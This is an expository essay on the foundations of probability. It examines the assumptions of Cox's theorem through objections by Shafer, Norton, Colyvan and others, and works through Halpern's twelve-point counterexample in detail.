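It follows that, on a suitable scale, the belief in A given X is the fraction of the true/false assignments making X true that also make A true. With no information, "there is life" is true in one of two cases, so the belief is 1/2. Adding the proposition "there are planets" gives four cases, and "there is life" is true in two of them, so the belief is still 1/2. The premise that life requires planets removes one of those two cases, which leaves "there is life" true in one of three, so the belief falls to 1/3.

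This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the number still depends on how much of their knowledge people write down. Suppose life also requires water, and water requires a planet. Then four cases remain and life gets 1/4. A chain of ten such preconditions lowers it to 1/12. Most people could name several preconditions for life if pressed, and it seems implausible that their reasonable degree of belief depends on how many they name.

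Shafer's example is an objection to equal division, which isn't one of Cox's assumptions. Somebody who gives life a probability of 0.1 on both lists is consistent with Cox's theorem. Shafer can still point out that 0.1 looks the same whether it comes from decades of astronomy or from a guess. Van Horn concedes that Bayesians have too many ways of representing ignorance and no general agreement on which to use. Jaynes looked for changes to a problem that leave one's information the same, and required the probabilities to stay the same too. This sometimes leaves several candidate distributions, or none.

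### The practical case for one number

Van Horn's last argument for the single number is that it is the simplest choice, and he reports that Jaynes also defended comparability on practical grounds. A single probability works with the familiar rule of maximizing expected utility, which means choosing the option with the best probability-weighted average result. Suppose a ticket costs 30 and pays 90 if the ball from the urn is yellow. For someone who gives yellow a probability of 1/3, the ticket is worth exactly its price. For someone with all 21 distributions, the expected result ranges from a loss of 30 to a gain of 30, so she needs a further rule. If she goes by the worst case, she will refuse both to buy and to sell the ticket at 30. De Finetti's betting argument doesn't apply to her, because she has no single price at which she would take either side.

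New information can also widen the bounds that a set of probabilities places on an event. Owhadi and Scovel (2015) discuss this odd effect, called dilation, in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. Suppose you toss a fair coin and, separately, a coin whose chance of heads is some unknown number b. The probability that the fair coin landed heads is exactly 1/2. A friend who has seen both coins then tells you only that they landed the same way up. The probability that the fair coin landed heads becomes b, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If your friend had said that they landed differently, it would have become 1 − b, which has the same range.

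These drawbacks are real, but they don't show that using a set is irrational. The economist Daniel Ellsberg used the three-colour urn to argue that single probabilities are the wrong tool for such cases. Many people would rather bet on red than on yellow, and on "yellow or green" than on "red or green". No single distribution allows both preferences, because the first requires red to be likelier than yellow and the second requires the opposite. A cautious person who judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning has both preferences, because she compares 1/3 with 0 in the first case and 2/3 with 1/3 in the second.

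Paul Snow complained that later writers had misread Cox as requiring a single probability distribution. Van Horn (1999), in *Re: counterexample to cox*, answered that Cox's views don't matter, since ideas must be judged on their merits.

### What remains without comparability

A reasoner who gives up comparability can keep much of Cox's approach. In *What is the plausibility of probability?*, Arnborg and Sjödin (2015) let belief values be only partially ordered, so some pairs have no ranking. They show that if the rules for "and" and "or" obey the ordinary laws of multiplication and addition, the values amount to a set of probability distributions, possibly with infinitesimal probabilities. In an earlier version, they had to assume this link between partial orders and sets of distributions, and admitted they had no compelling argument for it.

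The condition about arithmetic excludes some rules, including the rule for "or" in possibility theory. Under that rule, combining a value with itself returns the same value, and no change of scale can turn that into ordinary addition. Belief functions are closer to Cox's result. Arnborg (2006), in *Robust Bayesianism*, notes that sets of distributions are central both to robust Bayesian analysis and to some versions of Shafer's theory of belief functions.

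A similar conclusion follows from starting with choices instead of beliefs. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A representation of partially ordered preferences*, consider a person who can't rank every pair of options. If she meets their axioms, a set of expected utilities represents her preferences. With two more axioms, a set of pairs represents them, each pair consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function.

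*Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks* (2014) describes Halpern's plausibility measures, which are still more general. Their values can come from any partially ordered set with a top and a bottom, and they cover all the standard ways of representing uncertainty. These values needn't be things one can add or multiply, so Cox's rules don't apply to plausibility measures in general.

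Comparability alone doesn't guarantee a single probability either. According to a classic theorem in *Plausibility measures on test spaces*, an ordering of the propositions about finitely many outcomes matches some probability distribution only if it ranks every pair and meets a further technical condition. If it meets that condition but leaves some pairs unranked, some distribution still "almost agrees" with it, but that distribution may give probability 0 to something the reasoner considers possible.

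Van Horn's 2017 theorem suggests another way to defend comparability, since it assumes only a partial order and derives the full ranking. For example, suppose we want to compare the belief in A given "A or B", where A and B are unrelated, with the belief in some claim C given no information. A is true in two of the three cases that satisfy "A or B", and C is true in one case out of two. Irrelevant additions can turn these counts into four out of six and three out of six, and the fourth assumption then puts the two beliefs in order.

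But this proof applies only when the premise states all the relevant information as definite propositions. Van Horn leaves open whether this can always be done, or whether background knowledge can include mere tendencies for things to go together. Someone who thinks the urn is probably mostly yellow but can't say why has knowledge of the second kind.

### Propositions that are neither true nor false

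Cox's theorem applies only to propositions that are either true or false. Van Horn illustrates this restriction with a man called Jim, who is sitting at a table. Someone who sees him may be unsure whether he is over six feet tall, and a degree of belief describes that uncertainty. But if Jim measures five feet eleven, the claim "Jim is tall" is only somewhat true, and a more accurate measurement won't settle whether he is tall. Van Horn suggests replacing such claims with definite ones, such as "Mary said that Jim is tall".

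The philosopher Mark Colyvan argues in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* (2004) that, because of this restriction, the theorem doesn't establish probability as the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. He mainly objects to assuming the law of excluded middle, under which "A or not A" is always true. According to the blog post *Limits of Bayesianism*, whose author agrees with him, Colyvan thinks the theorem's logical assumptions are inappropriate in many, perhaps most, uncertain domains.

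Intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians prefer, does without this law. In it, a claim is true only if there is a proof of it, and its denial is true only if there is a refutation. Refuting "not A" doesn't amount to proving A, so "not not A" is not the same claim as A. Cox's argument then loses the equation S(S(x)) = x. It also loses the longer equation for S, because one step in its derivation recovers the belief in B from the belief in "not B". The argument for the product rule still works, because the grouping of "A and B and C" still makes no difference.

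Probability can also be kept in a modified form. One can require that the probabilities of A and B add up to the probability of "A or B" plus that of "A and B", but allow "A or not A" a probability below 1. If that probability is 0.6, A and "not A" might each have 0.3. The two numbers add up to less than 1, as they can with Shafer's belief functions, but here the reason is that the logic does not treat "A or not A" as certain.

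Van Horn answers that he set out to extend classical logic, not intuitionistic logic. This restriction is reasonable for questions such as whether a train will be late. But by making it, he also grants Colyvan's main point, since the uniqueness of probability then depends on which logic is chosen first.

### Propositions in quantum theory

In quantum theory, the law of excluded middle holds but a different classical law fails. Physicists represent the claim that a photon will pass a polarizing filter set at a given angle by a line through the origin of a plane, drawn at that angle. "Not" gives the perpendicular line, "and" gives what two lines have in common, and "or" gives the smallest space that contains both. Two different lines share only the origin, which represents an impossible claim, and together they span the whole plane, which represents a claim that is certain.

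Let A be "the photon passes at 45 degrees" and B be "the photon passes at 0 degrees", so that "not B" is "the photon passes at 90 degrees". In classical logic, the distributive law lets one split A into cases, so A is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and not B)". The law fails here because "A and B" and "A and not B" are both impossible, although a photon polarized at 45 degrees is certain to pass at 45 degrees.

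Holik, Massri and colleagues (2016), in *Generalized probabilities in statistical theories*, explain how to adapt Cox's method to such propositions. They begin with "or" instead of "and". If two propositions P and Q exclude each other, as perpendicular lines do, the belief in "P or Q" must be a function of the belief in each. Grouping doesn't matter for "or", so the function is associative, and on a suitable scale it is addition. The negation rule also follows, and the result is the standard form of quantum probability.

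But some familiar rules no longer hold. A photon polarized at 0 degrees has a probability of 0.25 of passing a filter at 60 degrees (A), and the same probability of passing one at 120 degrees (B), if it meets only that filter. The lines at 60 and 120 degrees span the plane, so "A or B" has a probability of 1, and "A and B" is impossible. The classical rule for "or" would give 0.25 + 0.25 − 0 = 0.5. Conditional probability is also hard to define in this setting, which is a serious problem because Cox's theory starts from Bel(A|X). For a single filter at a fixed angle, passing and not passing still behave classically, and so do their probabilities.

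Holik and colleagues also describe a derivation by Goyal, Knuth and Skilling that keeps the distributive law but assigns each proposition a pair of real numbers instead of a single number. The propositions are sequences of measurement results. With some further assumptions, the pairs must combine as complex numbers do, which leads to Feynman's rules for calculating quantum probabilities. The pairs are used in this calculation and are not degrees of belief.

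Physicists are still extending Cox's approach to non-classical propositions. In *The universal logic of repeated experiments*, Grillo (2026) constructs the propositions that describe many repetitions of a non-classical experiment and plans to use them to study reasonable expectation in Cox's sense.

### Reasoners who overlook equivalences

Even someone who accepts classical logic can't always follow it. Baldi and Hosni discuss a puzzle by Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Over 80% of experimental subjects get this wrong, and most of them say one can't tell.

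Cox's theorem requires that whatever follows from the information get the highest value and that equivalent propositions get equal values. Philosophers call the ability to meet such demands logical omniscience. Van Horn notes that a mechanical procedure can always decide whether two propositions are equivalent in his sense. The obvious procedure is to check every combination of truth values, but 50 elementary propositions have more than 10^15 combinations. Deciding whether any probability distribution satisfies a given list of constraints is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

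The problem is worse for arithmetic. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) considers beliefs about the results of computations that would take too long to run. It calls a belief assignment coherent if every theorem has probability 1 and, when two claims provably exclude each other, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. If a computation will output 7, there is a proof that it does, so a coherent reasoner must be certain of this without running it. No computer program can calculate a coherent assignment for all of arithmetic.

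One could avoid this by treating "the computation outputs 7" as a proposition with no internal structure. Van Horn's version of Cox's theorem then allows a belief of 0.1. But it also allows absurd combinations of beliefs, such as high confidence both that the output is 7 and that it is 8, unless the reasoner adds the missing arithmetic to her premises one fact at a time.

Garrabrant and colleagues instead constrain how probabilities behave before they become coherent. They consider a program that produces a better set of probabilities at each stage. Coherence in the limit is too weak a requirement, because the program could give a claim arbitrary values until it found a proof, then jump to 1. Their stronger condition, inductive coherence, concerns sequences of claims that a fast algorithm can generate. If the algorithm produces three claims at each stage, and there is always a proof that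 exactly one of the three is true, the sum of the program's probabilities for them must approach 1 as the stages go on.

The program therefore learns to give nearly equal probabilities to equivalent claims from such sequences, even if the shortest proofs of equivalence grow too fast for it to find them in time. Its probability for each fixed claim also converges, and together these limits are coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a program exists, but each stage may take exponential time or longer, and the condition sets no deadline for any particular claim.

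Later in 2016, Garrabrant and other colleagues proposed a stronger criterion, logical induction, which treats a probability as the price of a promise to pay 1 if the claim is true. It requires prices from which no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. This is closer to de Finetti's betting argument than to Cox's theorem.

Baldi and Hosni instead limit how far the reasoner thinks. At depth 0 she draws only immediate conclusions, such as A from "A and B", and she need not believe "A or not A". At depth 1 she may also split a problem into two cases, which is enough to solve the puzzle about Anne. Each further depth allows one more split inside the earlier ones.

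At depth 0, her beliefs about the three-colour urn are the same as Shafer's: 0 in yellow, 0 in green and 2/3 in "yellow or green". At depth 1 she considers the cases "yellow" and "not yellow" and divides the 2/3 between them. If she divides it equally, which she doesn't have to do, each colour gets 1/3. Baldi and Hosni prove that beliefs of this kind can match any probability distribution over n elementary propositions by depth n. So a reasoner who can't see every equivalence may still have beliefs that approach probability as she thinks further.

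With some restrictions on how she splits cases, checking constraints on her beliefs takes only polynomial time at any fixed depth. The time still rises steeply with depth. If the problem contains 100 distinct sentences, including those that are parts of longer ones, the proof's upper bound on the number of ways to split cases is 100 at depth 1, a million at depth 2, and 10^14 at depth 3.

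## The conjunction rule and its conditions

A reasoner who assigns one number to each belief and knows all of logic still needs a rule for "and". Cox's theorem assumes that her belief in "A and B" given X is a function F of only Bel(B|X) and Bel(A|B and X), and that F is continuous and strictly increasing. One belief measure with only three values has both a conjunction function and a negation function, but no rescaling turns it into probability. The requirement that F be strictly increasing excludes this measure, so that requirement needs a separate defence.

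### Which beliefs should count

There are four obvious candidates for the inputs to F: the beliefs in A, in B, in A supposing B, and in B supposing A. F could take any one or more of them, which gives 15 possible sets of inputs. Sets that differ only by swapping A and B count as one, because "A and B" is the same proposition as "B and A", so nine remain. The engineer Myron Tribus tried in 1969 to eliminate every set except Cox's, and Van Horn repeats the exercise with more scepticism.

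Short examples rule out five of the nine. Suppose the belief in "A and B" depended only on the separate beliefs in A and in B. For a coin toss, let A be "heads". Then "A and B" is as credible as "heads" if B is also "heads", but impossible if B is "tails". Someone who believes heads and tails equally has the same two inputs in both cases, so no function of those inputs can give both results. This argument doesn't apply to someone who never believes any claim exactly as strongly as its denial. But Van Horn shows that F would then be discontinuous, and that for some pairs of belief values it would make "A and B" impossible even when A and B were unrelated and each was possible.

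The belief in "A and B" also cannot depend only on the belief in A given B and the belief in B given A. When A and B are the same claim, each is certain given the other, so such a rule would make every claim equally credible.

The four surviving sets all contain Cox's pair, Bel(B|X) and Bel(A|B and X). One is the pair alone, and the others add Bel(A|X), Bel(B|A and X), or both. Tribus objected to using Bel(B|A and X) because A may contradict X, and one would then be reasoning from a contradiction. Van Horn finds this unconvincing, since one can pick an arbitrary value for such cases. Tribus left the set that adds only Bel(A|X) as an exercise for the student. Jaynes nevertheless reports in *The Quantitative Rules* that Tribus's analysis leaves only Cox's form and the same form with A and B swapped.

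Van Horn admits there is "no completely compelling reason" to prefer any of the four. He chooses Cox's pair because it appeals to many people's intuition and is the simplest, since every surviving rule needs at least those two beliefs.

Jaynes gives an intuitive argument for the pair. To decide whether a novel will be finished and will sell well, one can first ask whether it will be finished. If it won't be, the question is settled. If it will be, one only needs to know how well it will sell once finished. A belief about its sales that doesn't suppose it is finished would add nothing.

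Caticha's *Quantifying Rational Belief* (2009) uses associativity to try to complete the elimination. With the rule that adds Bel(A|X) to Cox's pair, the belief in "A and B and C" can be computed in two ways, which must give the same result. Joining A and B first uses Bel(A|B and X), but joining B and C first does not. If all the inputs can vary independently, F must therefore ignore either Bel(A|B and X) or Bel(A|X). Ignoring Bel(A|B and X) brings back the rule that the coin example ruled out, and ignoring Bel(A|X) gives Cox's rule.

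Caticha extends this argument to the rule with all four inputs, but the argument is weaker there. In probability theory, any three of the four beliefs determine the fourth if none of them is zero, so they can't all vary independently. *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions* also treats the four as independent variables when rejecting this rule. A rule that takes the square root of the product of all four beliefs agrees with probability theory. If A has probability 0.5, B has 0.4, A supposing B has 0.75 and B supposing A has 0.6, the result is √0.09 = 0.3, the correct probability of "A and B". This rule gives no better answers than Cox's, but it shows that the elimination is incomplete.

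### Does the rule already contain probability?

The philosopher of science Norton holds that no single set of rules governs all inductive reasoning. In *Why Not Bayes*, he argues that all proofs that beliefs must be probabilities are circular. The premises of a valid proof must be at least as strong as its conclusion, so these proofs already assume their conclusion or something stronger. He concludes that one might as well assume the conclusion openly.

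Norton finds the same fault in the conjunction rule. It looks natural to a probabilist because it resembles the product rule, but arbitrary to anyone else. Jaynes's argument assumes that degrees of support must follow the same steps as a deduction. Norton warns that such analogies often fail. Evidence that proves A and proves B also proves "A and B", but evidence can strongly support each of two claims and still refute their conjunction. He also asks why any function must connect the belief in "A and B" with the other four.

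The general argument applies to every valid proof, including proofs in geometry. A proof can still persuade people if they find each premise easier to accept than the conclusion. Norton answers that the conclusion here is contingent, meaning it could have been false, so the premises can't all be self-evident. That is a fair objection to the view that Cox's theorem derives probability from logic alone, but it doesn't show that the rule for "and" implicitly contains the probability calculus.

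The rule excludes some sensible ways of reporting beliefs. Suppose one adviser says that a bridge has a 1/2 chance of being funded and is certain to open on time if it is. Another says that the funding is certain, but that the bridge has only a 1/2 chance of opening on time. A cautious official always reports the lower of the two advisers' probabilities. She reports 1/2 for funding, 1/2 for opening on time if funded, and 1/2 for both together, since both advisers put that at 1/2. For two tosses of a fair coin, she reports 1/2 for heads on the first, 1/2 for heads on the second given heads on the first, and 1/4 for both. No function F can give both 1/2 and 1/4 for the same inputs, so Norton is right that assuming such a function exists is a substantive step.

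But excluding this official does not establish probability theory. Norton defends a way of representing ignorance that satisfies Cox's rules for "and" and "not" but cannot be rescaled into probability.

### A measure with three levels

Suppose a ring is in one of three rooms, a, b or c, and you have no idea which. Norton argues that you have no more reason to believe any claim about its location than to deny it. So "a" is as credible as "b or c", and "b" is as credible as "a or c". Since "a" implies "a or c", it can't be more credible than "a or c", and so can't be more credible than "b". By the same reasoning, "b" can't be more credible than "a". Repeating this argument for the other claims gives every claim that is neither certain nor impossible the same value, which Norton calls completely neutral support.

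One of Norton's examples is a puzzle by Richard von Mises. A goblet holds wine and water, and all you know is that the ratio of wine to water lies between 1/2 and 2. If you divide this range into three equal intervals and give each the same probability, the probability that there is more water than wine is 1/3. But the ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/2 and 2, and if you divide that range the same way, the probability is 2/3. Van Horn's reply to the Sirius example, that the two lists expressed different information, doesn't work here, because either ratio determines the other. Norton attributes the contradiction to the assumption that support must be probabilistic. As with Sirius, a follower of Cox can instead attribute it to the assignment of equal probabilities.

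Applying Norton's idea afresh to each state of information X gives the three-level assignment:

- Bel(A|X) = 1 if X implies A
- Bel(A|X) = 0 if X rules A out
- Bel(A|X) = 1/2 otherwise

The rule for "not" is S(x) = 1 − x. If X implies A, it rules out "not A", and if X leaves A undecided, it leaves "not A" undecided too.

The rule for "and" is F(x, y) = min(x, y), the smaller of the two inputs. If B is impossible, so is "A and B". If B is certain, supposing it adds nothing, so "A and B" has the same value as A. If B is undecided, the result depends on the value of A supposing B. If A is impossible supposing B, then "A and B" is impossible. If A is certain supposing B, then "A and B" is equivalent to B, so it is undecided. If A is undecided supposing B, then "A and B" could be true or false, so it is also undecided.

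| B | A | Bel(B) | Bel(A supposing B) | Bel(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | c | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| a or b | a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a or b | not c | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| a, b or c | a | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

No rescaling can turn these beliefs into probabilities. A rescaling would send the value 1/2 to some number q. Both "a" and its denial have this value, so q would have to equal 1 − q, which means q is 1/2. The three rooms would then have a total probability of 1.5, but the total must be 1 because the ring is in exactly one of them. With only two rooms, the values 1/2 and 1/2 would already be valid probabilities.

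This also explains why Cox's king of spades argument against giving every uncertain claim a probability of 1/2 doesn't refute Norton. Cox used the product rule, whereas the three-level assignment takes the smaller value. That assignment gives both "spade" and "king of spades" the value 1/2. The conjunction of the two is then 1/2 whether one starts from "spade" and takes the smaller of 1/2 and 1/2, or starts from "king of spades" and takes the smaller of 1/2 and 1.

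So Norton's charge does not hold for the bare assumption that F and S exist, because his own non-probabilistic logic satisfies that assumption. The charge is more plausible for the further conditions the theorem needs to exclude that logic.

### The example of Dubois and Prade

Dubois and Prade published an example of this kind in 1990. Halpern reports that it is a belief measure on a finite domain, with F = min and S(x) = 1 − x, and that it is not isomorphic to probability.

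Such measures can be less crude than the three-level assignment. Suppose you give "a" a belief of 0.3, "b" 0.7 and "c" 0.2, and the denial of a claim gets 1 minus the belief in the claim. Then "a or b", the denial of "c", has 0.8, and "a or c", the denial of "b", has 0.3. Given "a or b", you assign 0.3 to "a" and 0.7 to "b". Given "a or c", you assign 0.8 to "a" and 0.2 to "c", and given "b or c", you assign 0.8 to "b" and 0.2 to "c". The rule F = min then holds throughout. For instance, the belief in "a" is the smaller of 0.3 and 0.8 via "a or b", and the smaller of 0.8 and 0.3 via "a or c". But because 0.3 and 0.7 are the values of a claim and its denial, "a" and "b" would add up to 1 on a probability scale, which would leave nothing for "c", although you consider it possible.

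Snow (2001), in *The Reasonableness of Possibility From the Perspective of Cox*, shows that the linear measures in possibility theory also satisfy the equations in Cox's theorem. He concludes that possibility theory is a reasonable way, in Cox's own sense, to represent belief. According to Van Horn, admitting these measures requires loosening the condition on "not" as well as dropping the requirement of strict increase.

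### Which conditions exclude it

Requiring F to be strictly increasing directly rules out the three-level assignment. In the table, when B is "a or b", changing A from "a" to "not c" raises the belief in A supposing B from 1/2 to 1, but the belief in "A and B" stays at 1/2. Replacing min with another formula wouldn't help, because the assigned beliefs determine these values of F. Van Horn calls strict increase essential for this reason. If F were only required not to fall when an input rises, min would be allowed.

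Cox's own smoothness condition, twice differentiability, is less effective than it looks. It excludes min, as Halpern notes, but a different, smooth function can describe the same three-level beliefs:

F(x, y) = xy[1 + 4(1 − x)(1 − y)]

When both inputs are 0, 1/2 or 1, this function gives the same results as min. With inputs of 1/2 and 1/2, for example, it gives 1/4 × 2 = 1/2. Requiring twice differentiability therefore rules out min as a formula for these beliefs, but not the beliefs themselves. The smooth function fails Cox's further requirement that F be associative for all values. With inputs of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, one grouping gives about 0.53 and the other 0.56. But someone who uses only the three levels never has a belief of 0.8, so this failure never makes her contradict herself.

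Aczél used a different condition, which Halpern also discusses. If A and B exclude each other, the belief in "A or B" must be a strictly increasing function of the beliefs in A and in B. The three-level assignment fails this condition because its belief in "A or B" is not a function of those two beliefs at all. "a" and "b" each have the value 1/2, and so does "a or b". But "a" and "b or c" also have the value 1/2 each, and "a or b or c" is certain. Caticha's derivation starts from a similar function for "or", so it also excludes the three-level assignment.

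The rules for "and" and "not" already give the right answer for "or" in both cases, because they take account of whether A is still possible when B is false. If the ring isn't in b, it may or may not be in a, so "a or b" is uncertain. If it isn't in b or c, it must be in a, so "a, b or c" is certain.

### Are these conditions a matter of consistency?

The usual argument for continuity is that a tiny increase in the credibility of B, or of A supposing B, shouldn't make the credibility of "A and B" jump. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't rule out min, the rule that takes the smaller of those two credibilities, because min is continuous.

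Van Horn separates a weak claim about strict increase from a strong one. The weak claim is that if B becomes more credible and A given B becomes no less credible, then surely "A and B" must not become less credible. The strong claim is that "A and B" must become more credible. Many people feel this is true, but Van Horn acknowledges that others disagree. Jaynes says in *The Quantitative Rules* that common sense demands the increase, except where the other input represents impossibility. *The Cox Theorem* also justifies strict increase by appeal to common sense, and criticizes Cox and Jaynes for never justifying differentiability "except by hand waving".

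Terenin and Draper derive both properties instead of assuming them. They consider an endless sequence of ever weaker propositions that together cover every possibility, and assume that belief approaches certainty along it. Suppose someone has picked a positive whole number. The claims that it is at most 10, 100, 1,000 and so on form such a sequence. Under the three-level assignment, belief stays at 1/2 for every claim in the sequence, so it never approaches 1. This excludes the assignment on infinite domains, but not in the three-room example, which has only finitely many different claims.

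Van Horn's 2017 theorem has a condition closer to logic. A claim must be less credible than any weaker claim it implies. The three-level assignment violates this condition because "the ring is in a" implies the weaker claim "the ring is in a or b", yet both get the same value. One defense of the condition is that a prize ticket that pays if the ring is in a or b is better than one that pays only if it is in a, because it also pays if the ring is in b.

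That is a good reason to prefer the better ticket, but it doesn't settle how strongly to believe each claim. Anyone who understands the two claims can see which ticket is better without assigning them numbers. A person with three levels of belief can therefore choose the better ticket even if she thinks her evidence supports both claims equally.

If she treats 1/2 as a signal to accept even bets, she may stake 1 on each of the three rooms. She will then win one bet and lose two, for a net loss of 1 wherever the ring is. Norton accepts the arithmetic but thinks her mistake is taking the bets, not holding the beliefs, because someone with completely neutral support should refuse to bet on those terms. Cox's theorem was supposed to do without betting, so its defenders can't easily use this loss as an argument against her beliefs.

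Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, argues that some rankings of propositions that match no probability distribution, including those of possibility theory, merely restate rankings that do match one. Considered only as rankings, they are therefore just as rational as the probabilistic rankings they restate.

Consistency alone doesn't justify strict increase. The three-level assignment gives equivalent propositions equal values, and it gives a conjunction the same value however one breaks it up. A better defence is that a useful measure of belief should register partial gains in credibility. Caticha argues similarly that discrete categories are too crude for a theory meant to apply to every subject.

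The defence is strong when there is evidence to record. If a witness thinks she saw the ring in room a but isn't sure, a searcher with three levels can't record her testimony, because it neither proves nor rules out any of the rooms. The defence is weaker in Norton's original case, where there is no evidence about the ring for finer gradations to record.

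## Halpern's twelve-point counterexample

Requiring F to be strictly increasing excludes the three-level assignment but does not complete the proof. Halpern constructed beliefs about twelve possible cases for which F is strictly increasing and infinitely differentiable and S is simply 1 − x, yet no rescaling turns them into probabilities. Of the theorem's five assumptions, these beliefs violate only the last, which requires enough propositions. The example is harder to dismiss as crude than the three-level assignment because the reasoner has thousands of levels of belief and her numbers are almost exactly ordinary probabilities.

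### A draw with twelve entrants

The twelve cases, or points, are like entrants in a prize draw with one winning ticket. Halpern calls the number of tickets each entrant holds its weight, and the weights are very unequal.

| Entrants | Tickets held | Group total |
|---|---|---|
| w1, w2, w3 | 3, 2, 6 | 11 |
| w4, w5, w6 | 5 × 10^4, 6 × 10^4, 8 × 10^4 | 19 × 10^4 |
| w7, w8, w9 | 3 × 10^8, 8 × 10^8, 8 × 10^8 | 19 × 10^8 |
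| w10, w11, w12 | 3 × 10^18, 2 × 10^18, 14 × 10^18 | 19 × 10^18 |

Someone who knows only part of the result forms beliefs about who won. In most situations, she counts the tickets of the entrants who could still have won, and her belief in a claim is the share of those tickets that would make it true if drawn. If she knows that the winner is w1 or w2, her belief in w1 is 3/5.

She uses the true counts unless her information leaves w10, w11 and w12 all possible. In that case, she counts w10 as holding (3 − δ) × 10^18 tickets and w11 as holding (2 + δ) × 10^18, where δ is a tiny positive number. This exception applies to about one in eight of her possible states of information.

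Halpern makes δ small enough that whenever one ordinary ratio is larger than another, the corresponding belief is also larger. The twelve entrants produce only finitely many ratios, so there is a smallest gap between unequal ones, and any sufficiently small δ will work. For example, suppose the winner is among w1, w2, w3, w10, w11 and w12. The ordinary ratio for "w2 or w10" then exceeds 3/19 by about 1.4 × 10^-20, and the exception must not cancel that difference. This comparison alone requires δ to be below about 2.6 × 10^-19, so the reasoner shifts less than a third of a ticket from w10 to w11.

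Because of the powers of ten, when entrants from more than one of the four groups remain, those from the heaviest group hold nearly all the tickets. The reasoner's beliefs then differ by less than 0.002 from what they would be if only that group's entrants remained.

### Two groupings, two answers

Four of her conjunctions are enough to show that F can't be associative. In each row of the next table, she knows which group the winner belongs to, B narrows the winner down to two entrants, and A picks out one of the two.

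| Known | B | A | Belief in B | Belief in A supposing B | Belief in "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1, w2 or w3 | w1 or w2 | w1 | 5/11 | 3/5 | 3/11 |
| w4, w5 or w6 | w4 or w5 | w4 | 11/19 | 5/11 | 5/19 |
| w7, w8 or w9 | w7 or w8 | w7 | 11/19 | 3/11 | 3/19 |
| w10, w11 or w12 | w10 or w11 | w10 | 5/19 | 3/5 | (3 − δ)/19 |

Halpern chose the weights so that each of the ratios 3/5, 5/11, 11/19, 5/19 and 3/11 appears in two different rows. Beliefs about one group of entrants therefore constrain the F that she must use for another. Without the exception, the last two rows would both end in 3/19, which would be a sixth repeated ratio.

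Each row fixes one value of F, whose first input is the belief in A supposing B:

F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11

F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19

F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19

F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19

Now combine the three values 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in both ways. Joining the last two first gives

F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19

Joining the first two first gives

F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19

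If F were associative, (3 − δ)/19 would equal 3/19, which is false for every positive δ. Her beliefs determine all four values of F used here, so no associative function, even a discontinuous one, can describe those beliefs.

The same four rows show that the beliefs are not isomorphic to probability. If some rescaling p made the product rule hold, then p(3/5) × p(5/11) × p(11/19) would equal p(3/19) by the first and third rows, and p((3 − δ)/19) by the second and fourth. So p would give two different beliefs the same value, which a one-to-one rescaling can't do. This argument doesn't assume that p is continuous or that it preserves order.

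### Why F can still be smooth and increasing

The grouping argument in Cox's proof needs a chain of nested claims, and the draw contains no such chain for the values above. The chain would need a claim with belief 11/19, a narrower claim with belief 5/11 given the first, and a still narrower claim with belief 3/5 given the second.

The reasoner does go from 11/19 to 5/11 when she narrows "w4, w5 or w6" to "w4 or w5" and then to w4. But w4 is a single entrant, so she can't narrow the claim again. She also goes from 5/11 to 3/5 when she narrows "w1, w2 or w3" to "w1 or w2" and then to w1. To put 11/19 at the start of this chain, she would need information that gave "w1, w2 or w3" a belief of 11/19. Those entrants hold 11 tickets, so the others still in the running would have to hold exactly 8, but the next smallest holding is 50,000.

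In Halpern's terms, (3/5, 5/11) and (5/11, 11/19) are constrained pairs, but (3/5, 5/11, 11/19) is not a constrained triple. She cannot use both groupings to work out her degree of belief in any single claim about the draw, so she never arrives at two different degrees of belief in the same claim.

We still need an F that is smooth and strictly increasing. Her belief in the conjunction fixes the value of F at every constrained pair. No such F would exist if the same pair occurred in two places with different results, or if raising an input somewhere failed to raise the output. Since δ never reverses a comparison, these conflicts could arise only from ties, where ordinary ratios would give equal results but the exception changes only one of them.

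The pair (3/5, 5/19) is the obvious one to check, because 5/19 is also her belief in w4 when she knows that the winner is w4, w5 or w6, where the exception doesn't apply. If some narrower claim had a belief of 3/5 given w4, ordinary ratios would give 3/19 for the conjunction, and F would need two values at the same pair. No such claim exists, because w4 is a single outcome. The value 5/19 occurs once more, for "w4, w10 or w11" when both groups are in the running, but no narrower claim has a belief of exactly 3/5 there. Halpern's appendix checks other ties case by case but omits this pair.

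Once the values at the finitely many constrained pairs are consistent and increasing, one can fit a smooth, increasing surface through them. The the surface looks like ordinary multiplication with extremely shallow dents and bumps, including a dent of depth δ/19 at (3/5, 5/19). Halpern's F is also symmetric, returns one input when the other is 1, and returns 0 when either input is 0.

Adding further smoothness conditions would therefore not help. They restrict how F behaves between the belief values that occur, and a finite domain always leaves gaps between those values where F can be adjusted to meet the conditions.

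### Beliefs that add but do not multiply

The beliefs in Halpern's example also satisfy Aczél's condition for "or", which the three-level assignment failed, because beliefs in exclusive claims add up. If the winner is known to be w10, w11 or w12, the beliefs in w10 and w11 are (3 − δ)/19 and (2 + δ)/19, which add up to 5/19, the belief in "w10 or w11". The same holds for any two exclusive claims on any information, since the exception only moves tickets from one entrant to another. The belief in a claim's denial is always 1 minus the belief in the claim.

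So for any fixed state of information, her beliefs form a valid probability distribution. But the distributions for different states, taken together, violate the product rule. The rule requires her belief in w10 to be 5/19 × 3/5 = 3/19, but it is slightly less.

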